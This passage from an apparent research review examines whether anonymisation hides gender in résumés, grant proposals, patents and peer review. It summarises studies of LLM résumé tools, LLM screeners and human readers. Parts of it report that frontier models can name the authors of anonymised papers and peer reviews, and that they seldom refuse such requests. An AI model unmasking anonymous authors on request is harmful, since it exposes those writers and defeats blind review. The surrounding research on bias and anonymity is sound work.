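Most of the signal came from "Fachkraft", a German word for "specialist" that applies equally to women and men. German writers often choose it to avoid the gendered forms. The classifier selected it in all 30 runs for each of the three models, always as a sign of a woman's name. In GPT-4o-mini's résumés, the merged form "Fach-mann/-frau" was an equally consistent sign of a man's name.

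The model seems to have written "Fachkraft" rather than "Fachfrau" for many of the women, so the merged form "Fach-mann/-frau" mostly replaced "Fachmann" and still suggested a male applicant. Merging the two words would have worked if the model had used "Fachmann" for men and "Fachfrau" for women.

Leininger and colleagues attribute the result to subtle word choices, not openly gendered language. But for GPT-4o-mini, at least, part of the cause seems to be a male noun that the redaction failed to neutralise. Replacing all three words with "Fachkraft" would remove this clue. The researchers recommend neutralising such variants but did not test how far accuracy would then fall.

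Some clues would remain. Gemini used "Profi" (professional) more often in men's résumés, and Qwen did the same with "Sport" and "ergebnisorientiert" (goal-oriented). The last word fits the stereotype that men are ambitious. But the researchers also counted words from standard lists of assertive and caring language and found no consistent difference between women's and men's résumés.

A recruiter who reads "Fachkraft" is unlikely to suspect that the applicant is a woman, but software trained on biased hiring decisions might still learn to give résumés containing the word lower scores without anyone noticing. Whether this happens is unknown, because Leininger and colleagues tested only whether gender could be inferred and did not have people or software make hiring decisions.

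The simplest precaution is to leave the name out of the prompt and add it to the finished résumé. In this experiment, gender could affect the text only through the name. Without it, the model would have received the same instructions for women and men, and no classifier could have done better than chance. Leininger and colleagues recommend this precaution to applicants, but it can only stop the tool from adding signs of gender. A woman who tells the model that she trained as a "Kauffrau", or that she plays for a women's football team, has already revealed her gender.

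### What else writing tools add

A name can also change the career a model describes. Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025), in *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, had GPT-4o mini write 34,560 résumés for 54 occupations from only a name and an occupation. On average, the applicants with women's names were 1.6 years younger than those with men's names, had graduated 1.3 years more recently and had 0.9 fewer years of relevant experience.

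The same model then scored the résumés. Older applicants tended to score higher, and age raised men's scores more than women's. Deleting the names before scoring would not have restored the experience missing from the women's résumés. The effect should be much smaller for someone who supplies a full work history, because the model then has little to invent.

Models may also invent activities. In an example from *Small Changes, Large Consequences* (2025), a model added extracurricular activities to a product manager's résumé. It wrote that she mentored for Girls Who Code when her name was Heather Williams, and for Black Girls Code when it was Latoya Williams. An applicant who did not check the draft would submit a false claim that also signalled her gender.

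Adjectives may also hint at an applicant's gender. Ullasci, Rondina and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Bias in Generative AI-assisted Recruitment Processes*, asked GPT-5 to suggest jobs for 24 invented Italian graduates. The suggested job titles did not differ significantly by gender, but the model tended to describe women as empathetic and men as strategic. The test was small. Its results also conflict somewhat with the German word counts, so the pattern may depend on the model, the language or the task.

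An employer's own software can add a signal of gender if it processes the name first. Some recruiters read a language model's summary instead of the résumé. Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in the Tails*, generated nearly a million such summaries, varying only the applicant's name, across eight combinations of race and gender. The researchers told the models to refer to every applicant as "they", and almost no summary contained a name. The first three sentences of each summary, which covered the facts, barely changed with the name. The fourth, which assessed the applicant's fit for the job, varied more, especially with open models, which anyone can download.

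The researchers then had two of the models that wrote the summaries score the applicants from 1 to 10. When one of them, GPT-4o-mini, used only the fourth sentence, its scores for the eight versions of an applicant differed by at least two points in 14.0% of cases. The figure was 5.9% with the full summary and 5.4% with the original named résumé. No group consistently benefited from these differences. Most applicants whose assessments changed a lot with the name also got very different assessments when a model processed the same name twice. The name therefore seems to have made the scores somewhat more arbitrary without consistently favouring men or women.

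Rewriting can also obscure gender. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025) found that gender classifiers labelled more authors as men after language models had rewritten their texts. The effect was small, and retraining the classifiers on rewritten texts might undo it.

### Hobbies in place of names

Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) ran the most extensive screening test with gendered cues in *Small Changes, Big Impact*. They collected 100 job advertisements in Singapore and had a language model write one nameless résumé for each. They gave every résumé minor weaknesses so that its score could rise as well as fall. They then added a section listing languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies, and filled it in 40 ways, five for each combination of two genders and four ethnic groups (Chinese, Malay, Indian and Caucasian). Including the original, each job had 41 résumés, for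 a total of 4,100.

The researchers first asked models to guess the applicant's gender, and measured success by F1, which combines precision (the share of "woman" guesses that are right) with recall (the share of women identified):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For example, a model that identified 60 of 100 women, and was right in 80% of its "woman" guesses, would have an F1 score of 0.69 for women. With all four fields filled in, the models' macro-F1, which averages the scores for women and men, ranged from 0.911 to 0.980. The researchers then removed the fields one at a time to see which ones the models had used.

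| Fields in the résumé | Gemini 3 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.472 | 0.237 |
| Languages | 0.474 | 0.246 |
| Languages, activities | 0.774 | 0.579 |
| Languages, activities, volunteering | 0.861 | 0.676 |
| All four, including hobbies | 0.980 | 0.911 |

Languages were useless for guessing gender, although they alone were enough to identify ethnicity almost perfectly. Activities produced the largest rise, but the order of removal may have exaggerated their importance. The researchers always removed hobbies first, so they never measured what hobbies alone could reveal.

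These scores are high partly because Tan and colleagues, as they state, chose the details from common stereotypes. One Chinese man belongs to a robotics club, repairs electronics as a volunteer, and builds custom PCs. One Chinese woman belongs to an art club, paints children's faces at carnivals, and decorates journals. Real people rarely fit a stereotype so consistently. The researchers also instructed the models to guess from stereotypes and to answer "Unsure" only if a résumé contained no such details.

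Subtler cues can make guessing much harder. *Beyond the Name* (Chen and Xiao, 2026) reports a similar test of ethnic background on nine open models, using résumés for jobs in Sydney. All the applicants listed the same language, and the cues ranged from explicit to subtle. The models identified the background every time from explicit cues, but between 8.6% and 69.0% of the time from subtle ones. Chen and Xiao did not test gender, but a recovery score for gender probably depends just as much on the cues researchers choose.

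Tan and colleagues also tested 32 professionals from a public-sector organisation in Singapore, who judged five résumés each. Their F1 score for gender rose from 0.42 with none of the fields to 0.96 with all four. The 0.96 appears to leave out the 22.5% of judgements in which people said they could not tell. If those count as misses, the professionals identified gender correctly in about three-quarters of cases. They had also been told to guess, unlike an ordinary reviewer.

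### Choices and shortlists

Tan and colleagues then gave 18 models from 2025, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, two screening tasks. In the first, a model compared a résumé containing the four fields with the original version and chose the better candidate or declared a tie. Each pair appeared in both orders to cancel out any preference for the résumé shown first. A tie counted as half a win, so a model unaffected by the fields would give every group a win rate of 50%.

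The average win rate was about 60%, so the models slightly preferred résumés with the extra section, whatever it contained. Within each model, the best and worst of the eight groups differed by an average of 6.5 percentage points.

In the second task, the models scored every résumé from 1 to 100, and the researchers recorded how often each group reached the highest score for a job. If the fields had no influence, all 41 versions would tie and every group would reach the top score every time. On average, groups reached it about 30% of the time, with a gap of 6.3 percentage points between the groups with the highest and lowest rates.

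Most of the difference between groups followed ethnicity. Chinese and Caucasian applicants generally ranked highest, and Malay and Indian applicants lowest. The gender gaps were smaller and less consistent:

| Ethnic group | Direct comparison | Top scores |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese | Men ranked higher | Men ranked higher |
| Caucasian | Men ranked higher | Men ranked higher |
| Malay | Women ranked higher | Men ranked higher |
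| Indian | Women ranked higher | Men ranked higher |

For top scores, men ranked 0.79 to 1.15 places above women of the same ethnicity, out of eight places. Ranks don't measure how far apart candidates were, so these figures don't show how many women would lose a place on a shortlist.

Counting only top scores can also make a tiny difference look important, since a résumé that scores 84 when the best scores 85 counts as a failure. Chen and Xiao compared average scores and found that any shared effect of ethnicity was below 0.13 points out of 100. Such a gap would hardly matter to an employer who interviews everyone above 70, but it might matter to one who takes only the top scorers.

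Whether a comparison allows ties also affects the result. When Chen and Xiao forbade ties, the résumés with minority cues appeared to be selected 39% as often as those with Anglo cues. When they allowed ties, seven of the nine models chose a tie in at least 94% of comparisons, and the gap disappeared. Tan and colleagues allowed ties, so forced choices can't explain their results.

### Did the models respond to gender or to the hobbies?

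A model could prefer the man's résumé without inferring that he is a man, because a robotics club may suggest technical skill while decorating journals suggests no useful skill for most jobs. Tan and colleagues doubt that job relevance explains the gaps. They found that the groups ranked in a similar order across male-dominated, female-dominated and mixed occupations, and that the Chinese versions were still chosen most often when the résumés differed only in the languages listed.

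But both checks concern ethnicity. The comparison of occupations averaged women and men together, and the languages didn't indicate gender. The only result relevant to gender suggests the opposite. When the models weren't asked for reasons, Chinese men had the highest win rate in 15 of the 18 models for mixed occupations and in 12 for male-dominated ones, but in only four for female-dominated ones such as nursing. Either the models matched the applicant's apparent gender to the job or they rated robotics as less useful for a nurse, and the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

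There is better evidence that models act on inferred race. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) added a line about a college alumni group to anonymised résumés, naming either a historically Black college, such as Howard, or a predominantly White one, such as Georgetown. This biased the models' decisions. The bias fell significantly when the researchers altered the models' internal calculations to remove a pattern that tracked race, which they had found using separate data. If the models had been responding only to the colleges' prestige, removing information about race should have made little difference. The same test with gendered hobbies would show more directly whether a screener acts on gender.

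### Asking for reasons

Asking the screener to justify its decisions did not make it fairer. Tan and colleagues repeated both tasks, this time asking for two or three sentences of reasons before the verdict or score. The average gap between the best and worst groups rose from 6.5 to 7.2 points in direct comparisons, and from 6.3 to 7.2 in top scores.

The results for individual models suggest that asking for reasons doesn't reliably increase or reduce bias, although the researchers warn of a possible increase. In direct comparisons, the gap shrank for nine models and grew for nine. In top scores, it shrank for eight and grew for ten, a split that could easily occur by chance. These figures combine ethnicity and gender, so they don't show how the gender gap alone changed. The written reasons may not reveal a bias, because a model can give a plausible explanation that omits what influenced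 its answer.

In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026) also found that asking models for reasons did not reliably narrow the differences between women and men. They gave older models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, 120 real résumés under different names or pronouns. Asking for reasons made the models 15% to 40% less likely to hire anyone.

Those differences mostly favoured women in hiring. Across all models, women were about 14% more likely to get the job than men with the same résumé, although most models offered them slightly lower pay. In the Singapore study, where the models saw stereotyped hobbies but no names, men ranked higher for top scores. The two studies used different models, countries and questions, so the contrast may mean little. But Gerszberg and colleagues suggest that models may overcompensate when they detect a risk of bias. If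 so, a cue as obvious as a name might trigger the correction, while a hobby might not. Hiding names from an AI screener could then remove an advantage for women but leave any bias against typically female hobbies.

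## Whether human reviewers can guess who wrote a text

People can guess a writer's gender from text alone better than chance, although most of the evidence comes from tweets and other personal writing. A reviewer may also learn an applicant's gender by recognising the person, even if nothing in the text hints at gender. Language models can now help reviewers work out who the applicant is.

### Guessing gender from tweets

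In *Why Gender and Age Prediction from Tweets is Hard*, Nguyen, Trieschnigg and colleagues (2014) used an online game in which players saw 20 to 40 tweets by a Dutch Twitter user, with any names replaced, and guessed the user's gender and age. Players made almost 42,000 usable guesses about 200 users. Those who made at least seven guesses were right about gender 71% of the time on average, slightly more often than a logistic regression model (69%).

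The game showed the correct answer after every guess, yet players did not improve. But no session lasted longer than 18 guesses, far less practice than a classifier gets in training.

Flekova, Carpenter and colleagues (2016), in *Analyzing Biases in Human Perception of User Age and Gender from Text*, paid people in the United States to guess the gender of 2,607 Twitter users from 20 of each user's English tweets. Individual guesses were right 75.7% of the time. Nine people judged each user, and the majority was right 85.8% of the time. If the nine had erred independently, the majority would have been right about 96% of the time, so they probably often misjudged the same users. A selection panel rarely votes on an applicant's gender, so a single reader's accuracy is the better guide to anonymised review.

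Stereotypes explain some of the shared mistakes. Flekova and colleagues found that people gave too much weight to cues that do correlate with gender. People guessed too often that users who wrote about sport, politics, business or technology were male, and that those who wrote about shopping, housework, beauty or feelings were female.

These habits fail for people who don't write the way others expect of their gender. In the Dutch game, 77% of players thought that a 16-year-old boy who sent hearts and affectionate messages was female. Only 46% correctly guessed that a 40-year-old who joked about falling over and about the Dutch cabinet was a woman. Most players and the software were both wrong about the gender of 21 of the 200 users.

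### Redacted and formal writing

*Is it possible to identify patient's sex when reading blinded illness narratives?* (Andersson, Salander and colleagues, 2008) comes closer to anonymised review because it used redacted texts. These were 81 letters in which Swedish cancer patients described how they had received their diagnosis. The researchers changed "husband" and "wife" to a neutral word and removed clues such as prostate symptoms. Then 130 medical and psychology students each read about half the letters quickly and guessed the writers' sex.

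The students guessed the writer's gender correctly 61.7% of the time, and women and men did equally well. If a reviewer this accurate treated every guess as fact, about 23% of any bias would remain after redaction, by the same reasoning as for the patent classifier. Individual students' accuracy ranged from 27% to 83%, so redaction might remove much less of some reviewers' bias than of others'.

The students' reasons were also stereotyped. One woman wrote only two sentences, about a bad cough and rectal bleeding, and 55 of 60 students thought she was a man, mostly because the letter was short, factual and unemotional. All 61 readers of a 408-word letter about family, tears and support correctly guessed that a woman had written it. Students drew opposite conclusions about gender from some details, such as one patient's mention of a long wait to see a doctor.

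Readers can identify the writer's gender with near certainty in a few texts. In *The Effects of Gender Signals and Performance in Online Product Reviews*, three volunteers read 300 product reviews without seeing the user names, which signalled the writers' gender. They agreed that the writer was "definitely" a man or a woman in 53 cases, and were right in 52 of them. When "probable" verdicts were included, the majority was right about 204 reviews and wrong about 41, and the volunteers reached no agreement on the other 55.

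| Text | Readers | Individual guesses that were right | Majority verdicts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 to 40 Dutch tweets (Nguyen and colleagues) | Players of an online game | 71% | 84% |
| 20 English tweets (Flekova and colleagues) | Paid volunteers | 75.7% | 85.8% |
| Redacted patient letters (Andersson and colleagues) | Students | 61.7% | 73% |
| One product review (*The Effects of Gender Signals and Performance in Online Product Reviews*) | Three volunteers | Not given | 83%, where they agreed |

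Professional writing probably gives readers fewer clues to the writer's gender than any of these texts. Raters of the English tweets felt least sure of their guesses when users wrote about work or chose formal words such as "specified" and "negotiable". They felt surest when users mentioned family, clothes or beauty, topics that research papers seldom mention. The professionals in Singapore who guessed gender so well had read résumés full of stereotyped hobbies.

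Grant reviewers also became much less sure of applicants' gender after redaction. In *An experimental test of the effects of redacting grant applicant identifiers* (Nakamura, Mann and colleagues, 2021), scientists reviewed 1,200 applications to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), some in their original form and some without names and institutions. On a scale from 1 to 5, reviewers' average confidence in their guesses about gender fell from about 4.4 to 2.3. Unsure reviewers may still guess correctly, but they may be less likely to act on their guesses.

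When a text offers few clues, readers may assume that a man wrote it. The students guessed "man" for about 54% of the patient letters, although men had written only slightly more than half of them. In *A Cracked Mirror*, Fadaei, Moran and Yasseri (2026) had 1,060 US adults chat with language models and rate how masculine or feminine the models seemed. Even when the researchers told the models to be neither, people rated them slightly masculine on average. Such a default would help to hide women whose writing offers few clues. But people may imagine a chatbot as male for other reasons, and the raters of English tweets mistook more men for women than women for men.

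### Recognising the author

A reviewer who recognises an applicant usually knows the person's gender too. Le Goues, Brun and colleagues (2017), in *Effectiveness of Anonymization in Double-Blind Review*, measured how often reviewers recognised authors at three software conferences in 2016 (ASE, OOPSLA and PLDI). Reviewers were asked on the review form to name an author if they thought they could identify one. Nakamura and colleagues asked a similar question about the redacted NIH applications.

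| Programme | Reviews | Named an author correctly | Guessed wrongly | Made no guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASE | 1,029 | 9.8% | 3.8% | 86.4% |
| OOPSLA | 636 | 25.6% | 4.4% | 70.0% |
| PLDI | 1,154 | 19.1% | 6.7% | 74.3% |
| NIH applications | 3,580 | 21.6% | 6.1% | 72.3% |

Most reviewers did not name anyone, but those who did were usually right. At the conferences, 72% to 85% of the reviews that contained a guess named at least one author correctly. These figures cover only reviewers who thought they knew, so they don't show how well the others would have done if forced to guess. Some of the others may also have suspected someone without saying so.

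Each paper had several reviewers, which made it more likely that someone would recognise an author. At least one reviewer did so for 25% of papers at ASE, 44% at PLDI and 50% at OOPSLA. Reviewers who called themselves experts guessed more often than the others, but Le Goues and colleagues found that they were generally no more accurate.

A reviewer who correctly guesses one author may still be wrong about gender. Software papers often have several authors, and a reviewer who recognises a well-known male professor may not realise that his female student led the work. The NIH figures have a similar weakness, because about a fifth of the applications had more than one principal investigator and naming any of them counted as a correct guess.

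Reviewers often recognised authors from the work itself. At ASE, they most often cited the paper's topic (75 responses), followed by references to the authors' earlier work, data or code (31). In 21 cases, they had reviewed or read the paper before. Better redaction could remove some of the references, but it wouldn't help when a reviewer had already seen the paper.

Fields also differ in how openly authors share their work before review. Authors at a 2023 conference on theoretical computer science could post their papers online and give talks about them. Shah (2023), in *The Role of Author Identities in Peer Review*, analysed 451 reviews from that conference. Reviewers said they knew who the authors were in 24% of the reviews, had a reasonable guess in 19% and had no idea in 56%. Unlike the software conferences, this one did not check the guesses.

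### Naming authors with a language model

A reviewer who doesn't recognise the author can now use a language model to guess. Gloire and Mitra (2026), in *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review*, gave models a paper's title and abstract and five possible authors, who were the real last author and four people who worked on related topics. An open model, Qwen2.5-72B, ranked the real author first in 42% of cases. Twenty graduate researchers, who judged five papers each, did so in 11%.

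Random guessing would be right 20% of the time, so the model did about twice as well as chance and the people did worse than chance. The people also ranked the real author last in 39% of cases, where chance would again give 20%. Gloire and Mitra attribute the low score to the difficulty of the task, but even someone who knew nothing would average 20%. Participants may have been drawn to better-known names, or the scoring may be faulty. Either way, 11% is a poor estimate of what reviewers can do, and the model's reported "nearly fourfold" advantage is probably too large. The comparison also favours the model because the people judged only machine-learning papers, while the model's papers came from many fields, including medicine, where authors were easier to identify than in computer science.

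The model's task was much easier than a reviewer's because it was given a list of five names that included the right one. A reviewer using the same method would have to come up with such a list. The model's accuracy also depended heavily on which names were listed, rising to 69% when the four wrong ones came from unrelated fields. This suggests that the model mainly matched the paper's subject to each person's research.

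The experiment tested whether the model could pick the author from five candidates, not whether it could infer the author's gender. If all five are men, the list reveals the author's gender whatever the model picks. If the list is mixed, a wrong name may still belong to someone of the right gender. Lee cites Wyss and Overdorf's audit of social media posts, which found that when the true author was not among the candidates, software tended to pick someone from the same demographic group. A reviewer could therefore guess the wrong person and still show the bias that anonymity was meant to prevent.

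Newer models can often identify a writer without a list of candidates. Gloire and Mitra used models whose training data ended in 2023, and their answers in early trials without candidates were too patchy to analyse. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, from November 2026, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues gave newer models a single text, with no candidates and no web access. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 named at least one author of 46% of new papers on language processing, excluding papers that a detector had labelled AI-written. It also named the writers of 55% of some 15,000 peer reviews from a 2020 machine-learning conference. Those reviews had never been public, so the model could not have memorised who wrote them.

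A reviewer can use the model's stated confidence to judge when to believe it. On the public texts, Fable 5.2 was right 87% of the time when it gave an answer with at least 25% confidence. A classifier that is right about gender two times in three is not that reliable for most applicants.

Recognition depends heavily on how much a person has published. Fable 5.2 identified who wrote 76% of the conference reviews by people it rated very familiar, and none of those by people it did not know. For short stories by writers without a profile on Goodreads, a book-rating site, it named the writer only 4% of the time. Most job applicants and lone inventors have probably published too little for a model to name them, although it might still infer their gender from the text. A model may name established researchers even if their topic and wording don't indicate their gender.

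Gloire and Mitra, by contrast, found that a paper's least-published author was almost as easy to identify as its most-published one. The difference may be due to the list of names they supplied, because picking a little-known person from a list is easier than recalling one.

### Limiting what reviewers can find out

Language models make it much quicker to look for an author's name, and they can be used on papers that are not yet online. A reviewer who asks a model for leading work on the subject could also get the author's name without trying to break anonymity. Desai and colleagues asked Claude Opus 5.5 to name two researchers who worked on the problem in a paper, and told it that they were not asking who wrote the paper. It still named an author for 53% of 34 recent papers when given the title and abstract, but for only 12% when given five topic keywords.

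Conferences and funders could forbid reviewers from asking a model who wrote a submission, or from pasting submissions into a model at all. The second rule would also prevent most accidental discoveries, but reviewers could no longer use a model to help summarise or check the work. Neither rule would be easy to enforce on a reviewer's own computer. Shah cites a survey in which over a third of reviewers at two leading conferences had searched online for a paper they were reviewing.

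Rules for authors can remove some of the clues. Opus 5.5 named an author of 61% of the papers that cited their authors' own work, compared with 30% of the others, although the first group had only 18 papers. PLDI's organisers rejected submissions that revealed their authors, and told authors not to advertise their work during review. Even so, 13% of the papers accounted for 40% of the reviewers' guesses, so redacting a few submissions more carefully might prevent many guesses.

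Rewriting a paper in a different style would help much less. When Desai and colleagues had another model disguise the writing, the share of papers for which Opus 5.5 named an author fell only from 35% to 31%. For peer reviews by a small group of volunteers, accuracy fell from about 41% to 15%. A paper's methods and findings probably identify its authors more than its prose does.

The companies that run language models could also make them refuse such requests. Of the models tested, Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 refused most often, but for under 2% of the texts. The refusal rate depended on how the researchers accessed the model. Fable 5.2 gave no answer for about 26% of Reddit comments when they used Anthropic's coding tool, and for 1% when they used a direct connection for software developers. An organisation could offer reviewers an approved tool with instructions not to identify authors, but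 reviewers could still use another one.

Organisers can also ask reviewers to submit a score before they learn the authors' names. ASE and the theoretical computer science conference both revealed the names after the first version of each review. Reviewers at the latter could then change their scores, but did so in only 7.1% of the reviews that Shah analysed. Reviewers may be less tempted to search for the names if they know they will soon see them, though neither conference tested this. Organisers who keep the first scores can see how they changed after the names were revealed.

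None of these rules fully deals with an AI screener that can recognise the author on its own. A model that can name a paper's author when prompted may also link the paper to that person when prompted only for a score. The naming experiments did not test whether this affects the score. Organisers could compare a model's scores for work by authors it can and cannot identify, but they would have to allow for differences in quality between the two groups.

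## Scores and grants in real programmes

In one large grant programme, women received lower ratings than men even though reviewers did not see applicants' names. If the women and men had similar records, something other than names held the women back. At the US patent office, where examiners do see names, women seem to do worse when their names make their gender obvious. Both findings can be true, because a reviewer may respond to the name, the text or both.

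### Anonymous proposals to the Gates Foundation

Kolev, Fuentes-Medel and Murray (2019), in *Is Blinded Review Enough?*, studied a Gates Foundation programme that gives grants of $100,000 for new ideas in global health. From 17,311 proposals on infectious disease submitted between 2008 and 2017, they kept 6,794 from researchers at US universities and non-profit organisations. Judging by their names, about a third of the applicants were women.

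Reviewers saw only the proposal. They came from many fields, some outside academia, and did not confer before rating. On average, each reviewer had over 100 proposals to read per round. A reviewer could give one gold rating and up to five silver ones, and every other proposal got no rating from that reviewer, whether the reviewer thought it was decent or very bad. Strong support from a single reviewer could greatly improve a proposal's chances. Grants went to 635 proposals.

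To measure the gap between women and men, the researchers used ordered logit, a version of logistic regression for outcomes with a natural order (here no rating, silver and gold). In simplified form:

log-odds of a higher rating = b × (1 for a woman, 0 for a man) + effects of the round, the reviewer and other controls

The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Because the equation includes an effect for each reviewer, it compares women's and men's proposals that the same person rated. The estimate of b was −0.163, and e^−0.163 is 0.85, so women's odds of a higher rating were about 15% lower than men's, with a margin of error from 4% to 25%. Only about 6% of all reviews gave gold or silver, so the difference in odds means roughly 5.4% of reviews of women's proposals did so, compared with 6.3% for men's.

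In an October 2019 revision of their paper, Kolev and colleagues reported 1,042 silver and 230 gold ratings, down from 1,933 and 409 in the April version. The lower counts match the percentages that both versions give for the 21,453 reviews, so the April counts were probably a mistake. The regression results stayed the same.

The obvious explanations accounted for little of the gap. Topics with more women had, if anything, slightly higher average ratings, so choice of topic did not explain it. Women had careers about 30% shorter and had published less, which might have affected the quality of their proposals even though reviewers could not see it. Applicants who reapplied after a rejection got higher ratings, and women were less likely to reapply, apparently because they were earlier in their careers. Adjusting for topic, publications and repeat applications together reduced the gap in odds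 from 15% to 12%, which narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

### Broad and narrow words

The researchers then took the 500 most frequent words in the proposals' titles and descriptions, leaving out words like "and", and measured how unevenly applicants used each one across ten topics, such as malaria and HIV. They called the more evenly used half "broad" and the other half "narrow".

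More exactly, they took the logarithm of a word's rate of use in each topic and calculated the standard deviation of the ten results. A word equally common in every topic would score 0, and one ten times as common in five topics as in the other five would score about 1.2. The cutoff was about 0.75.

These frequent words differed significantly both in who used them and in the ratings of the proposals that contained them:

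| Words | Kind | More common in proposals by | Ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| community, health, oral, contraceptive, brain | Narrow | Women | Lower |
| transmission | Narrow | Women | Higher |
| study, determine | Broad | Women | Lower |
| tool, model, create | Broad | Women | Higher |
| control, detection, bacteria | Broad | Men | Higher |
| therapy | Broad | Men | Lower |

Overall, women used about 2.4% more narrow words than men and 1.4% fewer broad ones. A typical proposal contained 11 different words from the researchers' list of frequent words, so the difference was well under one word per proposal.

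To connect wording with ratings, Kolev and colleagues trained a program to predict ratings from the presence or absence of 500 words. They trained it only on men's proposals, then applied it to everyone's. It predicted slightly lower ratings for women. When the researchers added these predictions to the regression, most of the gap disappeared:

| What the comparison allows for | Coefficient for women | Women's odds of a higher rating |
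|---|---|---|
| Round and reviewer | −0.163 | 15% lower |
| Round, reviewer and topic | −0.141 | 13% lower |
| Round, reviewer, topic and publications | −0.134 | 13% lower |
| Round, reviewer and wording | −0.052 | 5% lower |
| Round, reviewer, topic, publications and wording | −0.027 | 3% lower |

Narrow words mattered more than broad ones. The researchers' fullest comparison estimates the gap for male reviewers separately. In that comparison, controlling for wording reduced the coefficient by 56%, from −0.173 to −0.076. The remaining gap was not statistically significant in any of these comparisons.

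That doesn't mean the gap was zero, because the margin of error in the table's bottom row runs from 14% lower odds for women to 11% higher. The size of the fall is also uncertain. The program had 500 words to analyse and few high ratings to learn from, so some words probably seemed important by chance. The researchers report no test on men's proposals that weren't used to train the program.

"Broad" and "narrow" are also less about style than they sound. Kolev and colleagues suggest that women write more cautiously and so describe their work in narrower terms. But their measure classes "bacteria" as broad and "health" as narrow, and it doesn't distinguish cautious sentences from bold ones. A project to detect bacteria differs from one to improve community health, even if both concern the same disease. The researchers say their result holds with finer topic categories, but they acknowledge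 in the October version that the words may reflect an applicant's research approach.

### A preference for wording or a guess about gender?

The program learned only from men, so men who used the low-rated words must also have tended to get lower ratings. This fits the idea that reviewers reward wording men use more often, a preference that would leave a gap between men's and women's scores under anonymised review even if no reviewer thought about gender.

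Anonymity doesn't rule out bias, although Kolev and colleagues treat it as if it did. Reviewers could have guessed an applicant's gender from the text, as classifiers do. A reviewer who took "community" as a sign that the applicant was a woman, and marked the proposal down for that reason, would also mark down a man who used the word. Training on men's proposals therefore can't distinguish reviewers' preferences about wording from their guesses about gender.

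"Women", "children", "maternal" and "infant" were much more common in women's proposals and are among the words most likely to make a reader think of a female author, but none had a significant link with ratings. If reviewers had been penalising applicants who seemed to be women, these words should have gone with lower ratings. "Tool", "model" and "create", which women also used more, went with higher ratings. Among the words that did go with lower ratings, "contraceptive" could suggest a female applicant, but "study" and "determine" hardly do. A preference for certain wording, or for the kind of research it describes, more likely explains most of the gap.

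Wording explains the female reviewers' scores less well. The gap came from male reviewers, while female reviewers rated women's proposals at least as highly as men's, and significantly higher after the researchers allowed for wording. Only 20 of the 132 reviewers were women, so this estimate is rough. The female reviewers may have shared research interests with the female applicants that the word lists did not capture, or they may have guessed who was a woman. Asking reviewers to guess each applicant's gender, as Nakamura and colleagues did with the NIH applications, would have helped to tell these explanations apart.

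### Whether favoured wording goes with better research

One could argue that the reviewers were right to prefer this wording. Perhaps people with better ideas describe them in broader terms, and the program detected quality that topic and publication records had missed. If so, the lower ratings would be deserved, and telling women to choose different words would only disguise weaker proposals.

Kolev and colleagues answer this by looking at applicants' later work. Among 500 funded applicants, those whose broad words matched the reviewers' preferences went on to publish about 12% fewer articles in top journals and win about 20% fewer NIH grants for each standard deviation increase in their predicted rating. Narrow words that reviewers favoured didn't predict better results overall either. Kolev and colleagues described the link between broad words and later work as a decrease in the April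 version of their paper, and as neutral to negative in the October version.

This answer is reasonable but not conclusive, because the applicants had already been selected. Suppose a proposal needs 10 points to win, and favoured wording is worth 3. An applicant who uses that wording needs only 7 points for the idea, while one who doesn't needs all 10. Among the winners, favoured wording will then tend to appear with weaker ideas, even if it appeared with stronger ones in the whole pool.

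Later publications and grants are also an indirect measure of a proposal, because they reflect a researcher's whole career, while the foundation was paying for one unusual idea. Among funded applicants, the reviewers' ratings didn't significantly predict any of the later results, so either the reviewers could not spot promising work or these results are a poor test of it. Text that was harder to read, by standard formulas, did predict more publications, although reviewers did not score it higher.

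Women's later careers count against the idea that their proposals deserved less. The researchers compared funded applicants with unfunded applicants who had received at least one high rating. Unfunded women published about 23% fewer top-journal articles than unfunded men, while funded women did about as well as funded men and gained more in NIH grants. But the foundation did not award the money at random, so the funded women may have differed from the unfunded ones in other ways.

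A follow-up provides better evidence that the reviewers' preferences were not simply a response to quality. *Gender Differences in Scientific Communication and Their Impact on Grant Funding Decisions* (Kolev, Fuentes-Medel and Murray, 2020) compared applications that a common pool of researchers had sent to the Gates Foundation and the NIH. Women's and men's writing differed in similar ways at both funders, but the same features of the text had very different effects on funding. If certain wording were a general sign of a good researcher, both funders should have rewarded it. However, the two funders want different things. The NIH sends applications to specialists who know the applicants' names, and a specialist may welcome a technical term that means nothing to a Gates reviewer from another field.

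A funder that wanted to weaken such preferences could ask reviewers to score the importance of the problem and the soundness of the method separately, which might reduce the influence of general impressions. The Gates data can't show whether this would work.

### Women's names and patent grants

Patent examiners see the inventor's name but cannot always infer gender from it. Jensen, Kovács and Sorenson (2018), in *Gender differences in obtaining and maintaining patent rights*, used this to estimate how much of women's lower success comes from examiners. They studied about 2.7 million US applications from 2001 to 2014 and counted an inventor as a woman or a man only if at least 95% of people with that first name were of that gender.

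All-women teams were 21% less likely to get a patent than teams of men. When the researchers compared applications within the same class of technology, of which there are more than 400, the gap fell to 7%. About two-thirds of the original gap therefore came from women applying more often in classes where all applicants are less likely to succeed. Comparing applications within much finer subclasses reduced the remaining gap by about a fifth.

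They then compared common and rare first names among inventors who applied alone. Anyone can tell that Mary is a woman and Robert a man, but few American examiners would know that "Kunnath" is a woman's name in the study's data. The inventor's lawyer and employer usually know her gender whatever her name is. So if women with rare names do worse than men with rare names, the cause should lie with the applicants or their inventions. Any additional gap between women and men with common names should come from the examiner.

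| First name | Women's chance of a patent, compared with men's |
|---|---|
| Most common | 8.2% lower |
| Rarest | 2.8% lower |

Jensen and colleagues conclude that about two-thirds of the gap comes from examiners. The two figures are the ends of a fitted line, not averages for two groups of women, and most names fall between them. The coefficients in their supplement imply a gap of about 10% for the most common names, which would raise the examiners' share to roughly three-quarters.

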